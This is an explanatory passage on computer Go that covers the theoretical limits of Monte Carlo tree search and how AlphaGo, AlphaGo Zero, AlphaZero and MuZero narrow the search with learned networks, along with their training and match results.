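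Even where the guarantee holds, it doesn't ensure that a program will play well after a practical number of playouts. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on artificial games in which every move has a random value and the sum along the path decides the winner. To find the correct move reliably, UCT needed on the order of b^(d/2) playouts, about the same as alpha-beta. With the usual values for Go, that would be about 10^180. Pachi, a strong MCTS program, used 100,000 playouts per move. In the test, UCT needed fewer playouts if a small rate of wrong moves was acceptable, which is closer to what a playing program needs.

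The worst case is much worse. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) study a game in which a single player can stop or continue at each of D steps. Stopping at the first step gives a reward just below 1, and each later step gives less, but a player who continues to the very end gets 1. Continuing looks bad in nearly every early playout, so UCT hardly ever explores it. The number of playouts before UCT finds the best path can grow like

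exp(exp(… exp(2) …)),

with more nested exponentials the larger D is. With three of them, the number is already about 10^703. Orseau and Munos prove related results for AlphaGo's search rule in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (2024).

Go contains positions a little like this, where a sacrifice looks terrible until the last move of a long sequence. But in most positions, a move that does well in random playouts is more likely to be good. MCTS depends on this regularity, which no convergence theorem guarantees.

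### A cost that does not depend on the number of states

Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng proved a more general result about planning when chance affects what happens after each action. Their method, sparse sampling, looks at only a sample of the states. From the current state, the program simulates each of the K possible actions C times, which gives K × C next states. It repeats this from each new state until it has looked H steps ahead. It then works backwards, averaging over the random outcomes and taking the maximum over the actions.

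The tree has (K × C)^H leaves, however many states the problem has. With K = 2 actions, C = 10 samples of each action and H = 5 steps, there are 20^5 = 3.2 million leaves, whether the problem has a thousand states or 10^170.

The method requires so much computation because of the horizon H. Kearns and his colleagues consider problems in which later rewards count for less, so a program can ignore the distant future. Suppose each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 10%, and the program may choose an action whose value is up to 0.1 below the best. Kocsis and Szepesvári give formulas for the size of the tree, up to constant factors. If we set these factors to 1, a problem with two actions requires a tree about 46 levels deep with 200 branches at each state, or about 10^106 leaves. This shows why they call the amount of work "overwhelmingly large".

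Go involves no chance, so one sample of each move is enough, and sparse sampling becomes an ordinary full-width search with b^H leaves. The reward comes only at the end of the game and is not discounted, so the horizon H is the length of the whole game, which gives 250^150 leaves. A planner therefore gains little from having fewer positions if the horizon stays the same. It gains far more from a good evaluation function, which lets it stop searching after a few moves.

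### Computer Go before October 2015

Crazy Stone won the nine-by-nine tournament at the 2006 Computer Olympiad. MoGo, another MCTS program, won the full-board tournament the following year. Later programs used Go knowledge to consider fewer moves. A later version of Crazy Stone used about 30,000 automatically generated patterns of stones to cut branches from the tree and choose more sensible moves in the playouts. Other programs used simple policies trained to predict human experts' moves.

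In 2009, the program Fuego beat a top-ranked professional on the nine-by-nine board without a handicap. The University of Alberta's *Computer Go Research* lists this as the first such win by a computer. On the full board, programs still needed a handicap of about six stones to beat a professional. The methods and computers were similar, so the difference between the two boards is better evidence that size matters than the comparison between Go and chess. But a larger board also has longer games and more groups fighting at once, so we can't attribute the difference to the number of positions alone.

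The handicaps kept shrinking. In 2012, the program Zen beat the 9-dan professional Masaki Takemiya with five stones and then with four. In 2013, programs beat other professionals with three and four stones. Zen also reached 6 dan, a strong amateur rank, on the KGS server. In 2014, Crazy Stone played a match without a handicap against Franz-Josef Dickhut, one of Germany's best amateurs. It won the first game by a point and a half but lost the match.

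Many experts thought that programs would need at least another ten years to beat professionals on even terms. Plaat recalls that progress seemed to have stalled at the level of strong amateurs. The forecast was reasonable given that the handicap had fallen from about six stones to three or four between 2009 and 2013. At that rate, programs would have needed another four to eight years to play even games with professionals, and longer to beat the best players. But this extrapolation assumes that methods keep improving at the same pace, and MCTS had already broken an earlier trend. In chess, Garry Kasparov had said in 1988 that no computer could beat him before 2000, but Deep Blue did so in 1997.

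## How AlphaGo narrowed and shortened the search

Like a chess program, AlphaGo stops searching before the end of the game and spends little time on moves that look bad. No strong chess program searches every possible position either, although Google DeepMind contrasted AlphaGo in 2016 with traditional methods that "construct a search tree over all possible positions". Computer Go had lacked a good evaluation function, and AlphaGo learned one from examples, along with a policy that picks out promising moves.

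Silver and colleagues start from b^d, the number of leaves in a uniform tree of width b and depth d, and explain that the value function reduces d and the policy reduces b. The table shows the number of leaves for different widths and depths.

| Moves per position | 150 plies | 20 plies | 10 plies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 10^360 | 10^48 | 10^24 |
| 10 | 10^150 | 10^20 | 10^10 |
| 3 | 10^72 | 3 × 10^9 | 59,049 |

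These numbers are only an illustration, since AlphaGo's tree has no fixed width or depth, but they show that both reductions are necessary. A search that considers ten moves per position instead of 250 still has 10^150 leaves if it continues to the end of the game, and a search that stops after ten plies still has 10^24 if it tries every move. With both reductions, the tree has 10^10 leaves, regardless of how many legal positions Go has. At five milliseconds per leaf, one processor would need about a year and a half to evaluate them all. With three moves per position, it would need five minutes.

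### Predicting human moves

AlphaGo's policy and value function are neural networks. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable weights, which training changes in small steps so that the output fits a set of examples better. AlphaGo uses convolutional networks, which had already worked very well on images. They treat the board as a picture of 19 by 19 pixels. Each layer applies the same small filters at every point of the board and passes the results to the next layer. In the policy network, the filters cover five by five points in the first layer and three by three in the next eleven. The result at a point can therefore depend on stones up to 13 lines away.

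The input consists of 48 numbers for each point. They include the colour of the stone there, its liberties, how long ago it was played and how many stones a move there would capture. The program also runs a small separate search to check whether a move would capture or save stones in a ladder, and two of the numbers record the results. The networks therefore started with some Go knowledge that people had programmed.

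The policy network learned from about 30 million positions in 160,000 games between strong players on the KGS server. For each position, training raised the probability of the move that the human had played. This took about three weeks on 50 GPUs, graphics processors that can run neural networks quickly. On a million positions kept back for testing, the best version gave the human move the highest probability 57.0% of the time, compared with the previous record of 44.4%. The other 43% aren't necessarily mistakes, because a position often has several good moves.

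The 57.0% version did not play in any match. It processes each position in all eight orientations and averages the results, which takes too long during a search. The table compares three versions. The last two columns show how often each one beat the network AlphaGo used in the match, first without search and then as part of AlphaGo's search.

| Policy network | Human moves predicted | Time per position | Wins without search | Wins with search |
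|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match version, 192 filters per layer | 55.4% | 4.8 ms | 50% | 50% |
| 256 filters | 55.9% | 7.1 ms | 67% | 55% |
| 256 filters, eight orientations | 57.0% | 55.3 ms | 69% | 5% |

Playouts, which Silver and colleagues call rollouts, require a much faster policy. AlphaGo uses a simple one based on small patterns of stones, which predicts only 24.2% of human moves but takes two microseconds per move.

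### Training the policy to win

A network that learns to imitate people also learns their mistakes. Silver and colleagues therefore made a copy of the policy network and trained it further by self-play. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, so that it would not learn to beat just one opponent. After each game, training made all of its moves more likely if it had won and less likely if it had lost. In symbols, the weights ρ change in proportion to

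```
z × ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ
```

for each move a that the network played in a state s, where z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This method is called policy gradient reinforcement learning.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and plays the second. It computes these probabilities from one score per move, and we can apply the rule directly to the scores. With a step size of 0.1, a win raises the second move's probability from 30% to 32.4%, and a loss lowers it to 27.7%.

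Training also makes a bad move more likely if the network won the game. The method still works because good moves turn up more often in won games than in lost ones, so the errors tend to cancel over many games. This deals with a reward that comes only at the end of the game, but it takes a very large number of games. The network played 1.28 million in one day of training.

The self-play network won more than 80% of its games against the network that only imitated people. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a search program that plays at a strong amateur level, without looking ahead at all. An earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% against Pachi. A program can therefore play well without searching a large part of the tree, because much of the computation was already done during training.

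### Judging a position that nobody has seen before

The value network takes a position and outputs a number between −1 and +1, the expected result for the player to move. Nobody has examples of the ideal target, the value under perfect play, so Silver and colleagues trained the network to predict the results of games that the self-play policy network played against itself. The output therefore approximates the result when a strong but imperfect player plays both sides.

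Their first attempt used the human games from KGS, and it failed because the network memorised the training examples, which is called overfitting. The mean squared difference between the predicted and actual results was 0.19 on the positions that the network had trained on, but 0.37 on new ones.

The 160,000 games contain about 184 positions each. All positions from a game have the same result, so the 30 million positions supplied only 160,000 separate results. Successive positions also differ by only one stone, apart from captures. The network could therefore memorise the results of individual games without learning why a position led to a win or a loss.

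Silver and colleagues then created 30 million new games and took one position from each:

1. They picked a random move number between 1 and 450.
2. The network trained on human games played both sides up to the move before that number.
3. The program played one completely random legal move.
4. The self-play network played both sides to the end of the game.
5. The position after the random move, with the final result, became a training example.

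To make the positions more varied, each game began with moves from the less predictable human-trained network and a random move. Training on these examples gave an error of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. The gap between training and test error shrank from 0.18 to 0.008. Comparing the gaps is safer than comparing the test errors themselves, because the two experiments used different games.

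Thirty million positions are about one in every 7 × 10^162 legal positions of Go. Almost every position in a new game is new to the network, unless it comes from a familiar opening. The small gap shows that the network had learned regularities that hold for such positions too. This is the main reason the number of positions did not stop AlphaGo. But the test positions came from the same kind of game as the training positions, so we can infer little from the result about unusual positions, let alone the randomly scattered stones that make up most legal positions.

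Taking positions from separate games is one way to prevent overfitting. Silver and colleagues used another for the AlphaGo Zero paper when they trained a single network on the human games to predict both moves and results. They gave errors in the predicted result very little weight.

Silver and colleagues also tested the first AlphaGo's value network on positions from human expert games. It was more accurate than the average of 100 fast rollouts at every stage of the game. A single evaluation was nearly as accurate as 100 rollouts with the self-play policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation. We would expect that factor if each rollout takes about 150 moves and runs the network once per move, since 100 rollouts would then run it 15,000 times.

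### Choosing which move to simulate

AlphaGo combines the networks in a Monte Carlo tree search. UCT, the usual selection rule, gives an infinite bonus to any move without visits, so a program using it must try every legal move once before repeating any. With 250 moves per position, trying every reply to every move takes 62,500 simulations.

AlphaGo uses a rule called PUCT instead. When a position joins the tree, the policy network assigns each legal move a prior probability P. The program then simulates the move with the highest score:

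```
score = Q + c × P × √t / (1 + N)
```

Here N is the number of visits to the move, Q is the average result of those visits for the player to move, and t is the total number of visits to all moves in the position. Results run from −1 to +1, so a Q of 0 means even chances. The constant c was 5 in the match against Fan Hui.

The table shows an invented position with 100 visits so far. We count the average of a move without visits as 0.

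| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 67 | +0.20 | 0.368 | 0.568 |
| B | 0.30 | 21 | −0.10 | 0.682 | 0.582 |
| C | 0.15 | 12 | 0.00 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| D | 0.01 | 0 | – | 0.500 | 0.500 |

For B, the bonus is 5 × 0.30 × 10 / 22 = 0.682. B gets the next simulation despite having the lowest average, because the policy network gives it a fairly high probability and it has had only 21 visits. If B's average stays at −0.10 after that simulation, its score drops to 0.56 and C gets the next one.

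If the averages of the other moves don't change, move D gets its first simulation after about 20 more visits to the position. A move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 would have to wait until the position has had about 170,000 visits. For comparison, AlphaGo's fast policy played about 1,000 rollouts per second from an empty board on each processor thread. With 40 threads and five seconds per move, that makes about 200,000 rollouts.

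PUCT never rules out a legal move with a positive prior, because the move's bonus keeps growing while the program visits other moves. But in a few seconds of search, many moves get no simulations, which is one reason AlphaGo's play is not a solution of Go.

The priors come from the network trained on human games, although the self-play network is the stronger player. Silver and colleagues report that the weaker network worked better in the search, "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", while reinforcement learning optimizes for the single best one. They give no figures for this comparison and did not test their explanation, but the explanation fits the formula. Suppose the best move in a position is the policy's third choice. If the policy gives it a prior of 0.15, its bonus before the first visit is 7.5 after 100 simulations, so the search will have tried it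 long before then. If a policy that concentrates more of its probability on its top choices gives it a prior of 0.001, the bonus is only 0.05. For guiding a search, it is therefore more important that a policy gives good moves a substantial prior than that it ranks them correctly.

The self-play network still helped the search, because a value network trained on its games worked better than one trained on the human-trained network's games.

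### Combining two evaluations

When a simulation reaches a position at the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates it in two ways. The value network gives an estimate v, and a fast rollout to the end of the game gives a result z. The evaluation is

```
V = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z
```

with λ = 0.5. If the value network outputs +0.4 and the rollout ends in a loss, the evaluation is −0.3. If the rollout ends in a win, it is +0.7. A single rollout is therefore very noisy, but the noise averages out when many simulations pass through the same move.

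The networks are slow, so AlphaGo adds a position to the tree only after more than 40 visits. Several threads search at the same time. To keep them from all following the same moves, the program temporarily counts each simulation in progress as three losses for the moves along its path.

At the end of the search, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. Choosing the move with the highest average would be less reliable, because a move with few visits can have a high average by luck. The program keeps the part of the tree below the chosen move and continues searching during the opponent's turn. It resigns if its best move has an average below −0.8, which corresponds to a 10% chance of winning.

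### Which parts made it strong

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo against the commercial programs Crazy Stone and Zen and the free programs Pachi, Fuego and GnuGo. With five seconds per move on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games. When its opponent started with four handicap stones, AlphaGo won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi.

AlphaGo's developers then removed parts of the program to find out what each contributed. The versions without a policy network got their prior move probabilities from a simple pattern-based policy. For comparison, Crazy Stone, another Go program, had a rating of 1,929.

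| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| Policy network and rollouts | 2,416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| Value network only | 1,655 |
| Policy network only, without search | 1,517 |
| Rollouts only | 1,457 |

Removing the policy network lowered AlphaGo's rating by 813 points, more than removing the rollouts (713) or the value network (474), even though reducing the depth shrinks b^d much more than reducing the breadth. The experiment doesn't measure the full effect of reducing the depth, because the rollouts and the value network both do this, and every version that searched had at least one of them.

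The version with the policy and value networks was stronger than any earlier program, even though it played no games out to the end during its search. Adding these playouts, called rollouts, still helped a lot. Silver and colleagues suggest that the two evaluations have different weaknesses, because the value network only approximates the results of games between strong players, while rollouts give exact scores for games between weak players.

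The ratings exaggerate some of the differences. A gap of 239 points separates the version with the policy network and rollouts from the version with both networks. The stronger one should therefore win 80% of their games, but it won 61%, with a 95% confidence interval from 52% to 69%.

Hardware also mattered. With 48 ordinary processors, AlphaGo's rating rose from 2,181 with one GPU to 2,890 with eight. A version spread over many machines, with 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs, reached 3,140, 250 points more. Even with one GPU, AlphaGo was rated above Crazy Stone, which ran on 32 processors without GPUs, so the large machines can't explain the whole improvement. But training took weeks on 50 GPUs, and the tests don't show how strong AlphaGo would have been with less training.

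In the Fan Hui match, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Silver and colleagues credit the policy network with choosing the positions more intelligently and the value network with judging them more precisely. But each evaluation took far more computation, so AlphaGo's total computation was not small. Deep Blue could evaluate 200 million positions per second, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In big win for AI, Google computer AlphaGo defeats legendary Go player*. At that rate, it could evaluate almost a million positions in the 4.8 milliseconds that AlphaGo's policy network took for one.

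### Ten games against Fan Hui

The version of AlphaGo with 176 GPUs, which later papers call AlphaGo Fan, played Fan Hui at DeepMind's London office from October 5 to 9, 2015. Toby Manning, the treasurer of the British Go Association, was the independent referee, according to the British Go Journal's *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* (2016). Each player had an hour per game, followed by three periods of 30 seconds. AlphaGo won the first game by two and a half points and the other four by resignation.

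AlphaGo and Fan Hui also played five informal games, with only the 30-second periods, and Fan Hui won two of them. Under the rules agreed beforehand, only the formal games decided the match, so the usually reported result of 5–0 is correct, but AlphaGo's record over all ten games was 8–2. If two players are equally strong, each has a 3% chance of winning all five games and a 5% chance of winning at least eight out of ten. The results are good evidence that AlphaGo was stronger than Fan Hui, though it did not always beat him.

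Fan Hui was a 2-dan professional, and the top rank is 9 dan. Many experts did not expect AlphaGo to beat one of the best players so soon. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reports that Jonathan Schaeffer, who had led the work on checkers, and the Go programmer David Fotland still predicted a win for Lee Sedol. In *8 years later* (2024), Lee recalls expecting an easy victory himself.

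### A stronger program in Seoul

The program that played Lee five months later, now known as AlphaGo Lee, differed from the one in the Nature paper. Its value network had learned from fast games that AlphaGo played with its full search, instead of games between policy networks without search. DeepMind repeated this process several times, so that a better program produced better examples for the next value network. Both networks were also larger and had trained for longer, and they ran on 48 TPUs, chips that Google had designed for neural networks. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues rate AlphaGo Fan at 3,144 and AlphaGo Lee at 3,739. DeepMind changed the training, networks and chips together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

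AlphaGo played Lee, the winner of 18 international titles, in Seoul from March 9 to 15, 2016. Each player had two hours per game and three extra periods of 60 seconds, and White received a komi of 7.5 points (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*). AlphaGo won four of the five games, losing only the fourth.

A 4–1 result is weak evidence of who is stronger, because if two players were equal, a given one would still win at least four of five games 19% of the time. The match did show that a program could win games against one of the world's best players without a handicap, which no program had done before.

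### Move 37

On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo, playing Black, placed a stone diagonally above a white stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. Google later reported that, based on its data, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the move. Hassabis calls the move decisive, because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place.

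This shows that AlphaGo could do more than copy human moves. If the policy network's prior was anywhere near 1 in 10,000, the search must have found enough good results for the move to outweigh it. But a low probability shows only that a move is unusual, not that it is good, and one win can't show that the move decided the game. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), an analysis with the newer program KataGo, provides some evidence about the move's quality. It found that KataGo would have played the same move after first exchanging another pair of moves.

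### Move 78

Lee won the fourth game after a surprising move of his own. AlphaGo had a strong position until Lee, playing White, placed a stone in the middle of the board at move 78. Google's data gave this move a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, too. AlphaGo answered with a mistake and resigned a hundred moves later.

WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes a message from Hassabis that reports the value network's output. The network estimated AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% at move 79, and the estimate dropped sharply only at move 87. Between those moves, AlphaGo chose its play using a badly wrong estimate of who was ahead.

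Many people called Lee's move brilliant, but it may not have worked against the best reply. Chris Garlock, the managing editor of the American Go E-Journal, spoke to the professional Michael Redmond the next day. In *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (2016), Garlock writes that Redmond had studied the game carefully and was convinced that the move failed. KataGo's analysis in AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) also keeps AlphaGo comfortably ahead after the move. If Redmond and KataGo are right, AlphaGo's 70% estimate was reasonable just after Lee's move, and the position became bad only because of AlphaGo's reply.

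The selection rule suggests how this could happen. A move with a very low prior gets few or no simulations, so AlphaGo would have done little work on the position that followed Lee's move before he played it. Once he had played it, the low prior no longer mattered, but AlphaGo still had to find the right reply. It failed to do so, which shows that its policy and value networks could both fail in the same position. The loss also rules out the idea that AlphaGo was close to perfect play, because it had probably been winning.

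### Estimates during the fifth game

In the last game, AlphaGo played White and let a group of its stones die around move 58, which looked like another blunder. In *Game 5*, a commentary for DeepMind, Fan reports that AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning hardly changed. A few moves later, the dead stones helped White gain a large area at the bottom of the board, because Black's usual defence there no longer worked. Fan still considers losing the group a poor choice from a human point of view, but he judges that White was not behind.

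He gives the following estimates for the rest of the game:

| Move | AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 26 | 56% |
| 68 | over 70% |
| 80 | 76% |
| 90 | 84% |
| 106 | 86% |
| 144 | 92% |

Lee resigned after 280 moves. The commentators went back and forth about who was ahead, and Hassabis describes the game as close until the very end. A small lead on the board can mean a high chance of winning, because AlphaGo was designed to maximize its chance of winning rather than its margin. A single game can't show whether the 84% estimate at move 90 was accurate, and two days earlier the same network had estimated a high chance of winning while AlphaGo was losing.

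## How self-play learning passed human play

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol first learned by imitating human players. AlphaGo Zero learned only from self-play. It started with random weights, so its first games consisted of random moves. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

By 1994, Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon had reached master level at backgammon by learning from games against itself. It trained a neural network to estimate the value of a position by moving each estimate towards the estimate for the next position in the game. Other programmers later used self-play for chess, Othello and Scrabble. Silver and colleagues point out in the AlphaGo Zero paper that these programs relied on game features designed by people. In Go, the self-play programs NeuroGo and RLGO had reached only a weak amateur level.

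### Training the network to match the search

AlphaGo Zero has a single network that outputs both the move probabilities p and the value v, which AlphaGo computed with separate networks. The program uses both outputs in a Monte Carlo tree search much like AlphaGo's, but without playouts. Each simulation ends with one evaluation by the network.

The search usually chooses better moves than the network does on its own, because it examines what can happen after each move. The program therefore trains the network to prefer the moves the search chose. The next search starts from a better network and chooses even better moves.

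This is a form of policy iteration, a method that Ronald Howard described in 1960. The method alternates between policy evaluation, which calculates the value of every state under the current policy, and policy improvement, which changes the policy to choose the actions that lead to the best values. If there are finitely many states and both steps are exact, the process ends with an optimal policy.

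An exact version would need a table with an entry for every state, which is impossible for Go. AlphaGo Zero replaces the table with a network, the exact values with the results of self-play games, and the exact improvement with a search. These approximations remove the guarantee that the policy keeps getting better. Plaat notes that such methods still lack a comprehensive theory, so the evidence that they work comes from experiments.

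### One position through the loop

Suppose Black is to move early in a self-play game, and only three moves are worth considering. The network gives the position a value of +0.10 and gives move A the highest probability. The program then runs 1,600 simulations, most of which visit move B because it does well. Each move's search probability π is its share of the visits.

| Move | Network's p | Visits | Search's π | p after one training step |
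|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 400 | 0.25 | 0.585 |
| B | 0.300 | 1,120 | 0.70 | 0.315 |
| C | 0.100 | 80 | 0.05 | 0.100 |

For the first 30 moves, the program picks each move at random according to π, so it has a 70% chance of playing B here. After that, it always plays the move with the most visits. If Black wins, the program stores the position with the search probabilities π and the result z = +1.

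Training draws batches of 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games. For each batch, it adjusts the network's weights θ slightly to reduce the loss:

```
loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a) + c × ‖θ‖²
```

The term (z − v)² is the error in the predicted result. Here it is (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81, and reducing it raises v. The network can't predict every result exactly, because similar positions can lead to either a win or a loss. If Black wins 70% of the games from such positions, the average error is smallest when v equals the expected result, 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

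The sum over all moves measures how far the network's probabilities are from the search's. It is 1.09 in the example and would fall to 0.75 if p matched π exactly. The last column of the table shows the effect of applying a step of size 0.1 directly to the scores from which the network computes its probabilities.

The last term is the sum of the squares of all weights, multiplied by c = 0.0001. It keeps the weights small, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual positions.

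In the first AlphaGo's self-play training, a win made all of the winner's moves more likely, including the bad ones. In AlphaGo Zero, the result directly affected only the value. The search gave the policy a separate target for every move, so its training on some 200 moves no longer relied on the final result alone. If Black had lost the game, training would have lowered v but still made B more likely.

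### Keeping the games varied

A self-play program only learns about positions that its games reach. In backgammon, the dice make every game different, but Go has no dice. Picking the first 30 moves at random helps vary the games. AlphaGo Zero also changes the prior probabilities at the start of each search to 75% of the network's probabilities plus 25% random noise. The noise falls mostly on a few moves. If the network gives a good move only 0.1% and the noise gives it 20%, its prior becomes about 5%, so the search will try it. If the move is bad, the search can still reject it.

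After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55%. An equally strong network would pass this test about 2% of the time. The best network then generates the next 25,000 games.

### The knowledge it was given

The AlphaGo Zero paper has the title *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, but the program did have some knowledge of the game. Silver and colleagues list four items:

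- The rules, including the legal moves in each position and the position that results from each move.
- Tromp and Taylor's scoring, which gives a definite result for any final board. The program also ended games after 722 moves.
- The geometry of the board. The input is a 19-by-19 image, and the network is convolutional.
- The symmetries. Training used all rotations and reflections of each position, and the network always sees the board from the side of the player to move.

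The network's design came from research on image recognition, and Silver and colleagues tuned the search settings in a preliminary run. They gave the program no strategic advice. It could even fill its own eyes, a move that all earlier programs excluded.

### Three days and forty days

In the three-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games, searching for about 0.4 seconds per move. If a game lasts 200 moves on average, that makes 12 years of searching, so about 1,500 searches must have been running at once. The program overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. The two programs played their 100-game match under the time limits used in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with 4 TPUs, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 TPUs.

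After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero tried to capture as many stones as possible, like a human beginner. After 19 hours, its games showed the basics of life and death, influence and territory. It also discovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later preferred variations that were previously unknown. It took much longer to learn ladders, although they are among the first things that people learn.

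A second run used a network with twice as many layers and lasted 40 days, with 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning method, but its training began with human games, and it kept AlphaGo Lee's playouts and hand-designed features. In January 2017, Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Silver and Hassabis report that it also beat Ke Jie.

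| Player | Elo rating | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui | 2,908 | – |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | 3,055 | – |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |

Master's 60 online games are much stronger evidence than the five games against Lee. If the professionals had had even a 5% chance of winning each game, they would have lost all 60 less than 5% of the time.

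The size of AlphaGo Zero's lead over human players is less certain. *Truth From Zero?*, a December 2017 post, puts it at over 1,500 Elo points, a gap at which the best human would win about one game in 5,600. But only two matches, against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, link the rating scale to human players. The ratings above AlphaGo Lee's come from games between programs.

Without search, the network's rating is 147 points above Fan Hui's, which gives it an expected win rate of 70% against him. At each turn, it evaluates only the position on the board and picks the move with the highest probability. Search adds another 2,130 points, so the strongest play still requires it.

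### Learning from people or from self-play

Silver and colleagues compared the network from the three-day run with a network of the same design that they had trained on the KGS games. They tested both on professional games that neither had trained on.

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Mean squared error in predicted results | 0.207 | 0.177 |

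(The text of the paper says that the human-trained network was better at predicting results, but its own table of errors shows the opposite.)

With the same search, the self-play network beat the human-trained one after less than 24 hours of training. A network can therefore become better at predicting human moves without becoming a better player. The comparison doesn't show that human games are useless, because the self-play network had about 30 times as many games to learn from and was trained on move probabilities from a search, while the other network was trained only on the move a person had played.

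Some of the improvement over AlphaGo Lee came from better network design rather than self-play. Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on the same set of self-play games. Using a residual network, which has shortcuts that let information skip layers, raised the program's rating by over 600 points. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more.

### A billion positions out of 10^170

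In the three-day run, AlphaGo Zero trained on 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions:

700,000 × 2,048 ≈ 1.4 × 10^9.

That is one for every 1.5 × 10^161 legal positions. The searches examined more positions than this. With 200 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move, 4.9 million games make about 1.6 × 10^12 evaluations, or one for every 10^158 legal positions. The 40-day run was about six times larger, which hardly changes the exponent.

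Nearly every position in a new game is still new to the network, so it has to rely on what different positions have in common.

Much of what the network learns is local. A three-by-three area can be coloured in only 3^9 = 19,683 ways, and the board contains 289 such areas. The training positions together contain about 4 × 10^11 of these areas, an average of 20 million per pattern. A convolutional network can apply what it learns about a pattern in one place elsewhere on the board. This suits Go because its rules are the same all over the board and depend on which points are adjacent. Even the smaller network, with 39 layers, is deep enough for its output to depend on every stone on the board.

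However, local patterns aren't enough on their own. A five-by-five area can be coloured in 847 billion ways, more than the number of such areas in all the training positions, so the network has to generalise even at this size.

Symmetry makes each training position count as eight. This is negligible compared with 10^161, but it is valuable when training data is expensive.

Good play also involves only a tiny share of the positions, since competent players never reach the random-looking ones that make up most of the total. But even if every position had only two moves worth playing, there would be 2^150, or about 10^45, ways to play 150 moves. So the small share alone can't explain the result, and the network must also correctly evaluate positions that only resemble those it trained on.

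Self-play doesn't work for every position. A strong player needs experience with the relevant kinds of situation, and ordinary self-play may never produce some of them. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a difficult Go problem that modern programs had all failed on, even though self-play makes them "very, very good at ordinary games". The developer of KataGo, one of these programs, trained it on this one problem for a week, using 28 GPUs.

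### One method for three games

AlphaZero learned chess and shogi as well as Go. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it allows for draws, does not use symmetry, and always generates games with the latest network, without first testing whether that network is an improvement. Its settings are the same for all three games, apart from the amount of noise and the schedule for the size of the training steps.

In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained a separate copy of the algorithm for each game. Each run used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 16 newer TPUs to train the network.

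| Game | Training time | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | won 91.2% |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | won 61% |

In chess, the result corresponds to a lead of only about 50 Elo points, because most of the games were draws. AlphaZero had won an earlier match with 28 wins and 72 draws, but *Truth From Zero?* reports complaints that Stockfish had a fixed minute per move, no opening library and too little memory for storing results. In the 2018 match, each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero also won matches against a newer Stockfish and against a version with a strong opening library, so Stockfish's disadvantages in the earlier match don't explain AlphaZero's success.

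AlphaZero searched about 60,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million. It still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's time.

These results also show that the method can do without some of Go's regularities. AlphaZero beat AlphaGo Zero without using symmetry, although it also trained on twice as many positions per step. The same type of network learned to play chess better than any human, even though chess suits a convolutional network less well than Go does. A pawn's moves depend on its row, and a queen can cross the board in one move.

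### Planning with a learned model

MuZero plans without the rules by learning to predict what its search needs. Schrittwieser and colleagues divide its network into three parts:

1. A representation function turns the recent board positions into a hidden state, which is a large set of numbers.
2. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a move, and gives the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
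3. A prediction function gives the move probabilities and the value for a hidden state.

The search uses only hidden states after the first step. Training starts from a position in a stored game, follows the next five moves that the players actually made, and compares the predictions at each step with what happened:

```
loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + c × ‖θ‖²
```

The sum runs over the starting position and the five steps after it. The loss doesn't require that the board can be reconstructed from a hidden state, so the network can leave out any detail that doesn't help to predict rewards, values and moves.

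MuZero's self-play games still followed the real rules, which determined the boards and the winner. Only its planning did without them.

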